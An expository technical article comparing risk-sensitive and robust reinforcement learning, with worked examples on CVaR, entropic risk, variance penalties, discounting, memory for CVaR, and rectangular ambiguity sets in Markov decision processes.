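# Risk-sensitive and robust reinforcement learning for cautious agents

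## Two ways to make an agent cautious

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The standard objective is to maximise the expected total reward, which is an average over possible outcomes. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, use two lotteries to show that this objective ignores risk. One pays 1000 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing, and the other pays 50 for certain. Most people take the certain 50, but an agent that maximises the average has no reason to prefer either lottery, because both have an expected value of 50. The average also doesn't reflect how well the probabilities are known, so the expected value would still be 50 if the 0.05 were a guess.

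A separate research field addresses each omission. *Risk-sensitive* reinforcement learning replaces the average with a score that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. *Robust* reinforcement learning keeps the average but computes it under the least favourable of several plausible models of the environment. Both changes make an agent more cautious, but about different things, so an agent that is cautious in one sense can be reckless in the other.

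### The model an agent plans with

Both fields describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice that consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. Suppose a software agent has the job of freeing space on a company's server. In its starting state, it has found a large folder that looks like a leftover from an old project. It can either delete the folder at once, which nobody can reverse, or ask the owner first. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the present state and the action. In this example, with invented numbers, deletion frees the space harmlessly with probability 0.99 and destroys the only copy of something important with probability 0.01. The reward is 10 for freeing space, −200 for destroying the file and −3 for the delay of asking. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities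 of the next state depend only on the present state and action, not on the earlier history (Grand-Clément, 2026, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*).

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, which may be random and may depend on everything the agent has observed so far. Each run of a policy produces rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, …, and the return is their discounted total, R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The return is random because the environment is random. (Grand-Clément uses "return" for the expected value of this total, while many other writers use it for the total itself.) Without discounting, the policy "delete at once" has a return of 10 in 99% of runs and −200 in the other 1%, for an average of 7.9. The policy "ask, and delete only with permission" has a return of 7 if the owner agrees and −3 if the owner objects, for an average of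 6.9. Under the standard objective of maximizing the average return, the agent should therefore delete at once.

The recommendation depends on the figure of 0.01. An agent usually estimates such probabilities from the frequencies in its record of past transitions, and this single best estimate is called the nominal model. Grand-Clément warns that a policy's value depends on the transition probabilities in a complicated way, so a policy that does well under the estimate may do badly under probabilities close to it. On the server, deletion has a higher expected return than asking only if the chance of destroying something is below 0.015. At 0.05, the expected return is −0.5 for deletion and 6.5 for asking.

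Optimisation makes matters worse because of the optimizer's curse, which Ou and Bi (2024) point to in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*. An agent that selects the policy with the highest estimated value tends to select one whose value is overestimated, so on average the results are worse than estimated. In a sequential problem, the same mistaken belief affects every step of the plan, so it does more damage than in a single decision.

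### Risk and ambiguity

Here, risk means variation in outcomes whose probabilities the agent takes as known, and ambiguity means uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. Machine-learning researchers make a similar distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which is chance in the environment, and epistemic uncertainty, which is lack of knowledge that more data would reduce. Rolling a fair die involves only aleatoric uncertainty, while rolling a die with an unknown bias involves both kinds. Enough rolls will reveal the bias, but the next roll will still be as unpredictable as that bias allows.

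A practical test for telling the two apart is therefore whether an agent's caution fades as it learns. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, analysed an agent that applies a risk measure to its uncertainty about the model's parameters. They found that it tends to underestimate a policy's true value, and that the gap widens with stronger risk aversion and narrows with more data. Caution about a fair die does not tend to fade in this way, since an agent that dislikes an even chance of losing ten will dislike it just as much after a million rolls.

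*Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) expresses the contrast with a risk measure ρ, a function that turns a distribution into a single number. A risk-averse agent works with one known model and maximises ρ(R), where ρ is applied to the distribution of the return R across runs. An ambiguity-averse agent treats the transition probabilities P as unknown. It computes the expected return E_P[R] under each candidate model, then applies ρ to the distribution of those expectations and maximises ρ(E_P[R]). The robust MDP is the case in which ρ picks out the lowest value, so the agent maximises the smallest E_P[R] over all the models it considers plausible.

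The two objectives differ in where they take the expectation. This kind of ambiguity-averse agent averages over the runs within each model, so it is neutral towards scatter among those runs. A purely risk-averse agent is sensitive to that scatter, but it has only one model and cannot account for whether that model is based on three observations or three million.

In the server example, the risk-sensitive and robust objectives happen to agree. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level α, a common risk measure, is the mean return over the worst α share of outcomes. At level 0.05, deletion has a CVaR of −32 and asking has a CVaR of 5. For a robust agent that considers any chance of destruction up to 0.05 plausible, the worst-case expected return is −0.5 for deletion and 6.5 for asking. Both agents therefore ask, and cases like this may be why people often speak of "caution" as if it were one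 property.

The risk-sensitive score still depends heavily on the model. If the true chance of destruction is 0.02 and not 0.01, the expected return of deletion falls by about 2, from 7.9 to 5.8, while its CVaR at level 0.05 falls by 42, from −32 to −74. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) argue in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* that, in general, a tail-weighted objective is most sensitive where estimates are most prone to error, because rare events leave few data. They conclude that a risk measure and a set of plausible distributions do different jobs and that "neither suffices alone". Their decision rule therefore has separate settings for how much of the bad tail counts and how large a set of distributions the evidence leaves open. The rule reduces to ordinary CVaR when the set contains a single distribution, and to the worst-case average when the tail includes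 every outcome.

### A familiar gamble and an unfamiliar tool

The two families lead to different choices in the following constructed example. An agent must choose once between two options. Option A is a familiar gamble that pays 20 or −10, each with a known probability of one half. Option B is an unfamiliar tool that pays 6 if it works and 0 if it fails. The agent estimates that the tool works with probability 0.9, but it has seen only a handful of trials, so any success rate from 0.3 to 1 remains plausible.

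| Objective | A: familiar gamble | B: unfamiliar tool | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return, nominal model | 5 | 5.4 | B |
| CVaR at level 0.5, nominal model | −10 | 4.8 | B |
| Worst-case mean over plausible models | 5 | 1.8 | A |

The expected return averages over all outcomes, while CVaR at level 0.5 averages over only the worse half. For A, that half consists entirely of losses of 10, so the CVaR is −10. For B, it contains all the failures, which have probability 0.1, and successes with a total probability of 0.4, so the CVaR is (0.1 × 0 + 0.4 × 6) / 0.5 = 4.8. The worst-case mean of B is 1.8, which assumes a success rate of 0.3. The worst-case mean of A is still 5, because the agent knows A's probabilities and so has no worse model to consider.

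Making the risk-sensitive agent more risk-averse does not make it avoid the tool, because B has a higher CVaR than A at every level α. The lead is 0.4 at level 1, where CVaR is just the expected return, 14.8 at level 0.5, and 10 at level 0.1 and below. The robust agent's choice can change with evidence, such as a run of successful trials. It switches to B once the lowest plausible success rate exceeds five sixths, since 6 × 5/6 = 5.

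CVaR favors B because the nominal model predicts that B will vary little, but it doesn't account for how the agent arrived at that prediction. The result is 4.8 whether the estimate of 0.9 comes from a handful of trials or a million.

The robust agent in the example is hardly cautious if a loss of 10 would bankrupt its owner, because it accepts an even chance of that loss. Its "worst case" is the worst model, and it still averages the outcomes within that model. The phrase has another meaning in control engineering. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (Wang and Chapman, 2021) describes worst-case methods that guard against the most harmful outcome a bounded disturbance can produce. An agent of that type would compare −10 with 0 and take the tool. An agent that combined the two families by computing CVaR at level 0.5 under the worst plausible model would also take the tool, because at a success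 rate of 0.3 the worse half of B's outcomes are all failures and score 0, against −10 for the other option. All of these calculations assume that a failed tool scores 0, so they would not account for the danger if the tool could in fact wipe a disk.

The distinction between risk and ambiguity matters even for a Bayesian agent, which expresses ignorance as a probability distribution over models. Suppose the agent believes that the tool's success rate is 0.3 with probability 1/7 and 1 with probability 6/7, so that the average success rate is exactly 0.9. If the agent merges both sources of uncertainty into one distribution over payoffs, the ambiguity is no longer represented separately. The payoff of B is 6 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, as before, and CVaR again selects B. Suppose instead that the agent applies CVaR at level 0.5 to the expected returns of the two models. The expected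 return of B is 1.8 with probability 1/7 and 6 with probability 6/7, and the mean of the worse half is again 4.8. The expected return of A is 5 under both models, so the agent selects A. The risk measure, its level and the agent's beliefs are the same in both calculations. The choices differ only because the measure is applied to outcomes in the first and to models in the second.

Han, He and Liu (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, argue for separate layers with an example from public policy. A policymaker wants to raise the average income of the poorest 5 per cent, but does not know the income distribution and has only a prior over the possible ones. Merging the layers means helping the poorest 5 per cent of the distribution that the policymaker subjectively expects, while separating them means helping the poorest 5 per cent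 in the less favourable half of the distributions that might be true. Han and colleagues grant that both uncertainties could be combined into a single broad notion, but they prefer the layered objective because it is easier to interpret and, in this case, fairer. The fairness is open to dispute, since it depends on how much weight unlikely distributions deserve. The layered objective does seem clearer, because a reader can see which part deals with chance and which deals with ignorance of the true distribution.

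### Origins of the two fields

MDPs date from the 1950s, when Richard Bellman and others used them to plan inventories and similar operations. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz describe a 1972 paper by Ronald Howard and James Matheson as the first work in the risk-sensitive branch and the source of the name "risk-sensitive Markov decision process". Howard and Matheson scored the total reward with an exponential function, which for mild risk aversion comes close to subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. The exponential criterion is mathematically easier to handle than the variance, and it dominated the field so much that many authors still use "risk-sensitive" to mean this criterion alone.

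Robust MDPs are almost as old. Ou and Bi trace them to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave, and for some decades they were called MDPs with imprecisely known parameters. Most of this early work used linear inequalities to bound the transition probabilities. The problems took a lot of work to solve, and the policies were often far too cautious because such bounds can represent statistical uncertainty badly. The modern form dates from 2005, when Iyengar, and independently Nilim and El Ghaoui, published much the same solution. They defined the plausible models by their statistical distance from an estimate, and showed that the usual step-by-step method for solving an MDP still works if the worst case at one state doesn't restrict the worst case at another. In 2012 Xu and Mannor added distributionally robust MDPs, in which the agent considers a set of probability distributions over the unknown parameters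 and can use more of its statistical information to be less pessimistic.

The two literatures developed largely in parallel. As late as 2026, Han and colleagues found only a few reinforcement learning studies that pursued risk sensitivity and robustness together.

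## Objectives over the distribution of returns

Most work on risk-sensitive agents scores a policy's distribution of returns by one of three measures: the mean minus a multiple of the variance, the entropic risk derived from exponential utility, or CVaR.

Suppose a policy returns −20 with probability 0.1, 0 with probability 0.3 and 10 with probability 0.6. Its mean is 4, and its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 84. A second policy mirrors these returns around the mean, so it returns 28 with probability 0.1, 8 with probability 0.3 and −2 with probability 0.6. It has the same mean and variance, but its rare outcome is a large gain instead of a large loss.

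| Score | Rare loss | Rare gain |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | 4 |
| Mean − 0.05 × variance | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.1 | −2.31 | 1.35 |
| CVaR at level 0.2 | −10 | −2 |

The variance penalty gives the two policies the same score, while the other two scores rank the policy with the rare gain higher. The worst fifth of the first policy's outcomes is half losses of 20 and half zeros, with an average of −10. The worst fifth of the second policy's outcomes are all −2.

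### Variance penalties

The first score is E[R] − λVar(R), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. It goes back to Harry Markowitz's 1952 work on investment portfolios and remains popular in finance. Because the variance squares every deviation, a return above the mean adds as much to the penalty as one equally far below it.

Scoring returns by their mean minus λ times their variance can make an agent reject a clearly better option. With λ = 0.3, an even chance of 0 or 10 has a mean of 5 and a variance of 25, so it scores 5 − 7.5 = −2.5, while a certain 0 scores 0. The agent turns down the gamble, although it is never worse than the alternative and is better half the time. In general, an even chance of 0 or G scores G/2 − λG²/4, which is negative once G exceeds 2/λ, so this agent would accept a free coin toss for 5 but refuse one for 10.

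This violates monotonicity, which requires that if one return is at least as high as another in every outcome, it scores at least as high. Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures*, report a consensus that any risk measure needs at least monotonicity and translation invariance, meaning that adding a fixed amount to every outcome adds the same amount to the score. Entropic risk and CVaR have both properties. On the coin toss for 10, entropic risk with β = 0.6 gives 1.15. CVaR gives 0 at every level up to 0.5, so a CVaR agent may be indifferent to the free gamble but never prefers to decline it.

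The variance penalty is safe when no return is far above the mean. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz derive the mean minus half the variance from a utility function that never decreases, but only for returns that exceed their mean by at most 1. For a general λ, the same calculation gives a limit of 1/(2λ), or about 1.7 at λ = 0.3. The winning toss exceeds this limit because its return is 5 above the mean.

Variance also makes planning harder. The usual method for an MDP, dynamic programming, works backwards from later states to earlier ones with the Bellman equation,

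V(s) = maxₐ { r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) },

where V(s) is the best expected return from state s. This works because the expectation of a sum splits into an immediate part and a later part. The variance of the whole return depends on its overall mean, which the agent cannot read off from the state it is in. Even when the penalty applies to the scatter of individual rewards around their long-run average, Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz note, the usual optimality equation fails.

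### Exponential utility

The second approach gives each return the utility −exp(−βR), with β > 0. The curve flattens as R rises, so a loss takes away more utility than an equal gain adds. Entropic risk converts the expected utility back into units of reward. It is the certain return that the agent would value as highly as the gamble:

ρ(R) = −(1/β) ln E[exp(−βR)].

To see why this is close to a variance penalty for small β, write μ for the mean and expand the exponential to second order: E[exp(−βR)] ≈ 1 − βμ + β²E[R²]/2. Since ln(1 + x) ≈ x − x²/2, the logarithm is about −βμ + β²(E[R²] − μ²)/2, and the term in parentheses is the variance. Multiplying by −1/β gives

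ρ(R) ≈ μ − (β/2) Var(R).

For the policy with the rare loss, the approximation is 3.58 at β = 0.01, and the exact value is 3.56. At β = 0.1, the approximation is −0.2 but the exact value is −2.31, because the terms left out of the expansion are now too large to ignore. The first omitted term depends on skewness, or whether the long tail is on the bad side or the good side. This is why entropic risk separates the two policies in the table. Entropic risk approaches the mean as β goes to zero (*Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, 2025) and the worst possible return as β grows without limit.

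The parameter β is hard to choose. *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (2024) lists dependence on the scale of rewards among the main limitations of entropic risk. If the designer of the first policy multiplied every reward by ten and left β at 0.1, the score would go from −2.31 to −177, whereas CVaR would scale in proportion, from −10 to −100. *RASR* (2022) also notes that values of β are difficult to interpret and hard to compare with CVaR levels. A person who has to set the level can understand "the worst 5 per cent of runs" much more easily than "β = 0.1".

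In exchange, entropic risk is easy to plan with. Without discounting, the exponential turns a sum of rewards into a product:

exp(−β(r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + …)) = exp(−βr₀) × exp(−β(r₁ + r₂ + …)).

The first factor is already fixed when the agent reaches the next state, so it scales every option there equally and cannot change their order. The agent can therefore average over what follows each next state, take the logarithm and move one step back:

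V(s) = maxₐ { r(s,a) − (1/β) ln Σ P(s′|s,a) exp(−βV(s′)) }.

This has the form of the Bellman equation, with entropic risk in place of the expectation. An agent that follows it doesn't need to remember the rewards it has already collected.

### What discounting does to the risk parameter

With a discount factor γ, the return is r₀ + γR₁, where R₁ is the return counted from the next step. The exponential now splits into exp(−βr₀) × exp(−βγR₁), so the agent evaluates R₁ with the parameter βγ instead of β. After n steps the parameter is βγⁿ. An agent that maximises the entropic risk of its discounted return therefore becomes less risk-averse with each step and ends up close to maximising the mean.

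Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz show the effect with an example from a 1976 paper by Stratton Jaquette. Every second step, the agent chooses between a bold gamble that pays 0 or 4 with equal probability and a cautious one that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1. Their means are 2 and 1.4. With γ = 1/2 and β = 1, the entropic risk of the bold gamble at the first choice is 0.68, against 1.10 for the cautious one, so the agent starts cautiously. At the second choice, two steps later, the gambles are the same but the risk parameter has fallen to 1/4. The entropic risks are now 1.52 and 1.26, and the agent takes the bold gamble from then on.

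A different problem arises if the agent restarts its calculation each time with the original β instead of letting the parameter shrink. *Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost* (Osogami, 2012) compares two possible bills. The first is for $1,000, due in a year with probability 0.3, and the second is for $2,000, due in two years with probability 0.1. The yearly discount factor is 0.92 and the risk parameter is 0.001 per dollar. Today the second bill looks slightly better, with a risk-adjusted cost of 367 against 373 for the first. Just under a year later, with no new information about either bill, the second costs 425 and the first 415, so the agent prefers the first. This preference is time-inconsistent because the agent no longer wants to carry out its earlier plan merely because time has passed.

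The remedy that Evan Porteus proposed in 1975 is to hold the parameter constant. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) writes the resulting objective as a nest,

V = r₀ + γρ(r₁ + γρ(r₂ + …)),

with entropic risk applied to what follows each step. In Jaquette's example this agent takes the cautious gamble every time. The constant parameter makes a single stationary policy optimal, but the objective is no longer the entropic risk of the discounted return.

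*Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues, 2026) builds learning algorithms on Porteus's equation and equates its solution with the expected exponential utility of the discounted return. *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (Naskar, Vivek and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the first paper, states instead that the two objectives can rank stationary policies differently. Porteus's version raises an average to the power γ, whereas the direct calculation averages the γ-th powers, and the two are equal only when the quantity being averaged does not vary. For tasks that have non-negative rewards and are certain to end under every stationary policy, Naskar and colleagues show that the optimal values of the two objectives differ by at most K(1 − γ) on the exponential scale, where K is an upper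 bound on the expected length of the task. Porteus's objective is therefore a good substitute when tasks are short and γ is close to 1, but less clearly so in other cases.

### CVaR and the need for memory

CVaR at level α has a form better suited to optimisation than "the mean of the worst α share". R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev published it in 2000, and for returns it reads

CVaR_α(R) = max_η { η − (1/α) E[(η − R)⁺] },

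where (x)⁺ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The number η is a threshold, and the expectation is the average shortfall below it. The best threshold is the return that separates the worst α share from the rest. For the policy with the rare loss at level 0.2, that is η = 0. The shortfall is 20 with probability 0.1, so the score is 0 − 5 × 2 = −10, as in the table. Thresholds of −20 and 10 both give −20.

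CVaR is a coherent risk measure, which means that it is monotone and translation-invariant, scales with the rewards and never penalises diversification. Every coherent measure is also a worst-case mean over some set of reweighted probabilities, and proofs of its link with robustness start from this fact. Unlike entropic risk, the CVaR of a whole return cannot be computed recursively from the state alone, so the optimal policy may depend on the rewards collected so far as well as the current state.

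Suppose an agent loses either 10 or nothing on a fair coin toss, then reaches the same state in both cases. There it can stop, which pays 0, or accept a gamble with an even chance of winning 10 or losing 5. The objective is to maximise CVaR at level 0.5. A policy that depends only on the current state can't distinguish the two histories, and its CVaR is −10 whether it always stops, always gambles or gambles with any fixed probability. A policy that gambles only after losing 10 returns −15 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise, so its CVaR is −7.5.

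Memory helps because CVaR averages evenly within the bad tail. After losing 10, a run that stops is already among the worst half, so the agent should take a gamble with a positive mean. After losing nothing, the gamble could only move an acceptable run into the tail. The right action therefore depends on how much the agent has already lost, which the current state doesn't include.

The solution is to put it there. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott showed in 2011 that dynamic programming works for CVaR if the state also records the reward collected so far. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) gives a convenient version for undiscounted tasks. The agent carries a number b, which starts at the threshold η, and subtracts each reward from it:

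b ← b − r.

The variable b is the amount the agent still has to earn to avoid a shortfall. For a fixed η, the problem is then an ordinary MDP on pairs (s, b) in which the agent minimises the expected final shortfall. In the coin example, the best η is 0. After a loss of 10, b is 10. Stopping leaves a shortfall of 10, while gambling leaves 0 or 15, an average of 7.5, so the agent gambles. After no loss, b is 0. Stopping leaves no shortfall, while gambling leaves an average of 2.5, so the agent stops. This is the policy that scored −7.5.

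An outer search over η completes the method. The extra coordinate is continuous, so the state space becomes much larger. With discounting, the agent must also track the current discount factor γⁿ. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz generalize the result to a family of risk measures. For exponential utility, the agent again doesn't need to track the collected reward, only the discount factor. Other researchers tried to save space by tracking a changing risk level instead of the reward. That recursion can fail to find the best CVaR policy, but *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) confirms that methods based on accumulated reward are unaffected.

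### Static and iterated risk

The coin example used static risk, which applies the risk measure once, to the whole return. Iterated risk applies it at every step, to the value of the next state, as Porteus's objective does with entropic risk. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) calls these "non-recursive" and "recursive" risk, and other authors call them static and dynamic risk.

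An iterated CVaR agent in the coin example would stop whatever the result of the toss. When it reaches the choice, it compares a certain 0 with a gamble whose CVaR at level 0.5 is −5, and the 10 it may have lost no longer matters. Its static CVaR is −10, which is 2.5 worse than the best plan's. A static agent that recalculated its CVaR from scratch after losing the toss would also stop, abandoning the plan that was best at the start. The iterated agent never has this conflict, because its calculation at each state is part of the one it made at the start. Bäuerle and Glauner prove that under suitable conditions iterated objectives have a Bellman equation and an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, and that for coherent measures over an infinite horizon the same rule is optimal at every step.

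The drawback is that the score becomes hard to interpret. Osogami considers a traveller whose route takes 10 minutes in normal traffic, which has probability 0.9, and anything from 20 to 80 minutes in heavy traffic. With minutes counted as negative rewards, static CVaR at level 0.5 is −18, the average over the worst half of journeys. Iterated CVaR first averages the worst half of journeys within each kind of traffic, which gives −10 and −65, and then averages the worst half over kinds of traffic, which gives −21. Unlike the static value, this is not defined as the average over a fixed share of journeys. Entropic risk has the same value in its static and iterated forms in this undiscounted problem. Osogami's two CVaR values differ even without discounting, so Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz's remark that the static and iterated problems then coincide cannot hold for CVaR.

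Applying CVaR at every step can make an agent extremely pessimistic. If each of ten steps gives a reward of 1 or −1 with equal probability, the static CVaR of the total at level 0.5 is about −2.5. The iterated CVaR is −10, the total when every step gives −1, which happens in one run out of 1,024. A level that sounds moderate for a single step can therefore mean planning for the worst case over a long task. Iterated CVaR can also be less pessimistic than static CVaR. On Osogami's second route, which takes 0 to 20 minutes in normal traffic and exactly 50 in heavy traffic, the iterated CVaR is −22 and the static CVaR is −22.4.

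Applying a utility function to each reward separately and summing the results does not solve the problem. Osogami compares paying $1,000 today with a 4.75% chance of having to pay $1,000 on each of twenty days. The second option costs $950 on average but may cost $20,000, so a cautious person could well prefer the first. No utility function of the daily payments yields that preference, at any discount factor, because each day's risk is small when considered alone. Iterated CVaR without discounting yields it at every level below 0.95.

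Static CVaR suits a designer who cares about the worst 5 per cent of complete runs, and it requires giving the agent a memory. Iterated risk is more workable if the agent will replan as it goes or has no natural starting point, but its risk level must be set with the number of steps in mind.

### Learning the objectives from samples

So far the agent has known its transition probabilities. A learning agent sees only sampled transitions. Q-learning, the simplest standard method, keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of the expected return from taking action a in state s. After each transition it moves the estimate a small step towards r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′). The random errors in these targets cancel out on average, but not with entropic risk, which takes the logarithm of an average, and this differs from the average of logarithms.

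Thoppe and colleagues propose two ways around this for Porteus's objective. One algorithm keeps a second table that quickly tracks the average inside the logarithm, while the Q-values move slowly towards the logarithm of that table. The other works with exponentiated values throughout, so the average is on the outside and a single transition gives an unbiased target. The paper illustrates the objective's behaviour with a small example. A safe action gives a reward of 0, and a risky one gives a reward of 1 but has a 1% chance of leading to a state with a reward of −10 at every step for ever. At γ = 0.9, the ordinary Q-values are 0.83 for the safe action and 0.92 for the risky one. With a risk parameter of 0.1, they are 0 and −47.6.

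The original proofs mostly established convergence in the limit. Naskar and colleagues showed how fast the algorithms converge. For both, the expected error shrinks roughly as 1/√n after n updates, apart from logarithmic factors, even when the data come from one continuous run. They also tested the learned policies on a 48-square grid with a cliff along one edge, with a penalty of 1 for each step and 30 for a fall. Ordinary Q-learning took the short route beside the cliff. A risk parameter of 0.0001 changed little, but at 10 both algorithms kept further from the edge, the single-table version more consistently over ten repetitions. The experiment confirms that the substitute objective produces caution on this small grid, but it is weak evidence about larger problems.

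For tasks that never end, researchers usually drop discounting and study the entropic risk per step over a long run. Vivek Borkar proposed a Q-learning algorithm for the cost version of this problem in 2002 and proved that it converges. *Two-timescale variational Q-learning for ergodic risk-sensitive control of Markov chains* (2026) points out several potential sources of error before the algorithm converges. Mirza, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Time Analysis of Risk-Sensitive RL via Noisy Power Iteration*, give what they believe are the first guarantees for a finite amount of data in this setting. Their method repeatedly applies a sampled estimate of the exponential Bellman equation and rescales the result, because the values would otherwise keep growing or shrinking. Reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² samples, so halving the error takes about four times as much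 data. However, they warn that in the worst case one constant in this bound grows exponentially with the number of states.

CVaR requires other methods. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole distribution of the return from each state, not just its mean, so any risk measure is easy to compute. This alone does not solve the memory problem. In the coin example, an agent with a perfect estimate of the remaining return's distribution would still stop after a loss if it chose the action with the best CVaR from that point on. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) explains that earlier distributional planning could optimise only expected utilities, the same class of objectives as classical dynamic programming. Adding the running reward, which the paper calls "stock", to the state allows the method to optimise CVaR as well. The paper also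 combines the idea with DQN, a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network.

Policy gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters directly, without a value table, to make good runs more likely. For CVaR, the common procedure samples N runs, keeps the αN with the lowest returns and tries to improve those. With α = 0.05, a batch of 1,000 runs leaves 50 to learn from. *Return Capping* (2025) stresses that the discarded runs include all the best ones, so the agent can't learn from them.

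As a result, learning may stop altogether, which *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls "blindness to success". If an agent reaches a goal in 30% of its runs and otherwise gets exactly 0, then at level α = 0.2 every run in the selected tail has the same return. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) describes how the gradient then vanishes, because the tail contains no better and worse runs to compare and the successful 30% lie outside it. The 2022 paper proves that the chance of escaping this situation falls exponentially with the gap between the share of tied runs, here 0.7, and α, so sparse rewards and strong caution are a particularly bad combination.

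*Return Capping* keeps every run and cuts off returns above a threshold. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula justifies this because, for a fixed η, the shortfall (η − R)⁺ equals η − min(R, η), so maximising the average capped return is the same as minimising the average shortfall. A run that reaches the goal now scores higher than one that fails, as long as the cap is above the returns of failed runs. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) instead adds a second objective, the α-quantile of the return, which the agent can learn from all its data. Both papers report better sample efficiency than the basic method. But CVaR policy gradients commonly train policies that see only the current state, and in the coin example such a policy cannot get above −10, however much data it is trained on.

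## Worst-case objectives over sets of models

With U as the ambiguity set, the collection of models that the agent considers plausible, the robust objective is

max_π min_{P∈U} E_P[R].

The inner minimum is the robust value of the policy π. Researchers often read this formula as a game in which the agent commits to a policy and an imaginary adversary then picks the model in U that gives that policy the lowest value. Using the formula doesn't require assuming that the real environment is hostile.

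If U is built from data, the robust value comes with a statistical guarantee, which Grand-Clément sets as an exercise. Suppose U contains the true model with probability 0.95. When it does, the chosen policy's true expected return is at least its minimum over U, which is the value the agent calculated. The policy therefore does at least as well on average as the agent calculated, with probability at least 0.95. An ordinary agent has no such guarantee, since the optimizer's curse tends to make its calculated value too high.

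### The robust backup

For the most widely used kind of set, the Bellman equation needs only one change:

V(s) = maxₐ { r(s,a) + γ min_{p∈U(s,a)} Σ p(s′) V(s′) },

where U(s,a) is the set of plausible next-state distributions after action a in state s. Computing the right-hand side once for a state is called a backup.

Suppose an action has no immediate reward and leads to one of three states, worth 10, 5 and 0, with nominal probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Without discounting, an ordinary backup gives 7 + 1 + 0 = 8. The set U(s,a) contains every distribution over these states within L1 distance 0.4 of the nominal one, where L1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes in probability. Probability taken from one state must be added to another, so it counts twice, and the adversary can move at most 0.2. Moving probability from the best state to the worst lowers the expected value by 10 per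 unit, while any move that involves the middle state lowers it by only 5. The worst distribution is therefore 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and the robust backup gives 5 + 1 + 0 = 6. A robust agent would therefore choose another action worth 7 for certain, which an ordinary agent would turn down.

To solve the whole problem, the agent repeats such backups for all states until the values settle. Grand-Clément shows that each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, as in an ordinary MDP. At γ = 0.9, 44 sweeps remove at least 99% of the initial error.

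### Rectangular sets

The robust backup minimises separately for each state and action. This gives the right answer if the adversary's choice for one state and action never restricts its choice for another. A set of models with this property is called rectangular, by analogy with a rectangle, where a point's horizontal coordinate doesn't restrict its vertical one.

Rectangularity makes the problem tractable because it turns the adversary's task into an MDP. For a fixed agent policy, the adversary selects a next-state distribution at each state from those available there, to minimize the agent's total reward. The distributions are the actions in this MDP and the rewards are negated, so dynamic programming solves it. Grand-Clément stresses the symmetry between agent and adversary. An ordinary MDP is easy to solve because a policy is a collection of independent choices, one per state, and a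 rectangular set gives the adversary the same freedom.

Independence can hold for each state-action pair, which researchers call (s,a)-rectangularity, or only between states, which they call s-rectangularity. In a slightly simplified version of one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent has two actions. The left one leads to a good state worth 1 with probability p, the right one with probability 1 − p, and otherwise the agent gets nothing. Any p from 0 to 1 is plausible. With an s-rectangular set, the adversary must choose one p for both actions, so an agent that tosses a fair coin reaches the good state half the time whatever p is. With an (s,a)-rectangular set, the adversary can choose the probability for each action separately, so it can make both fail, and the guaranteed value drops from 0.5 to 0. Ou and Bi describe this as the difference between an opponent that commits in advance and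 one that reacts to the action. They note that s-rectangular sets generally give less conservative policies. However, the agent may have to randomise to act optimally with these sets, whereas for (s,a)-rectangular sets some deterministic policy is always optimal.

Memory can also improve a policy's robust value. Suppose only p = 0 and p = 1 are plausible and the agent faces the same choice every second step. One trial then reveals which action works. At γ = 0.9, a policy that chooses its first action by coin toss and then always uses the action that works has a robust value of 4.29, against 2.37 for the best policy without memory. If every p in between is also plausible, this advantage disappears, because at p = ½ both actions are equally good and there is nothing useful to learn. Grand-Clément proves more generally that when an s-rectangular set is closed and contains all mixtures of its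 models, some optimal policy depends only on the current state, so the standard robust agent has no reason to experiment during a run.

Under the same conditions, the set also contains a single worst model for which the robust policy is an ordinary optimal policy. A robust agent then behaves like a conventional agent that pessimistically believes this model is the true one.

### Why general sets are hard

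Many real uncertainties are not rectangular. For example, suppose a delivery drone flies to an island and back in a steady wind of unknown direction. The outward flight earns 10 with probability p and the return flight earns 10 with probability 1 − p, because a tailwind on the way out is a headwind on the way home. The expected total is 10 for every p. A rectangular set that covers the same range for each flight also includes a headwind in both directions, so the worst-case expected total is 0.

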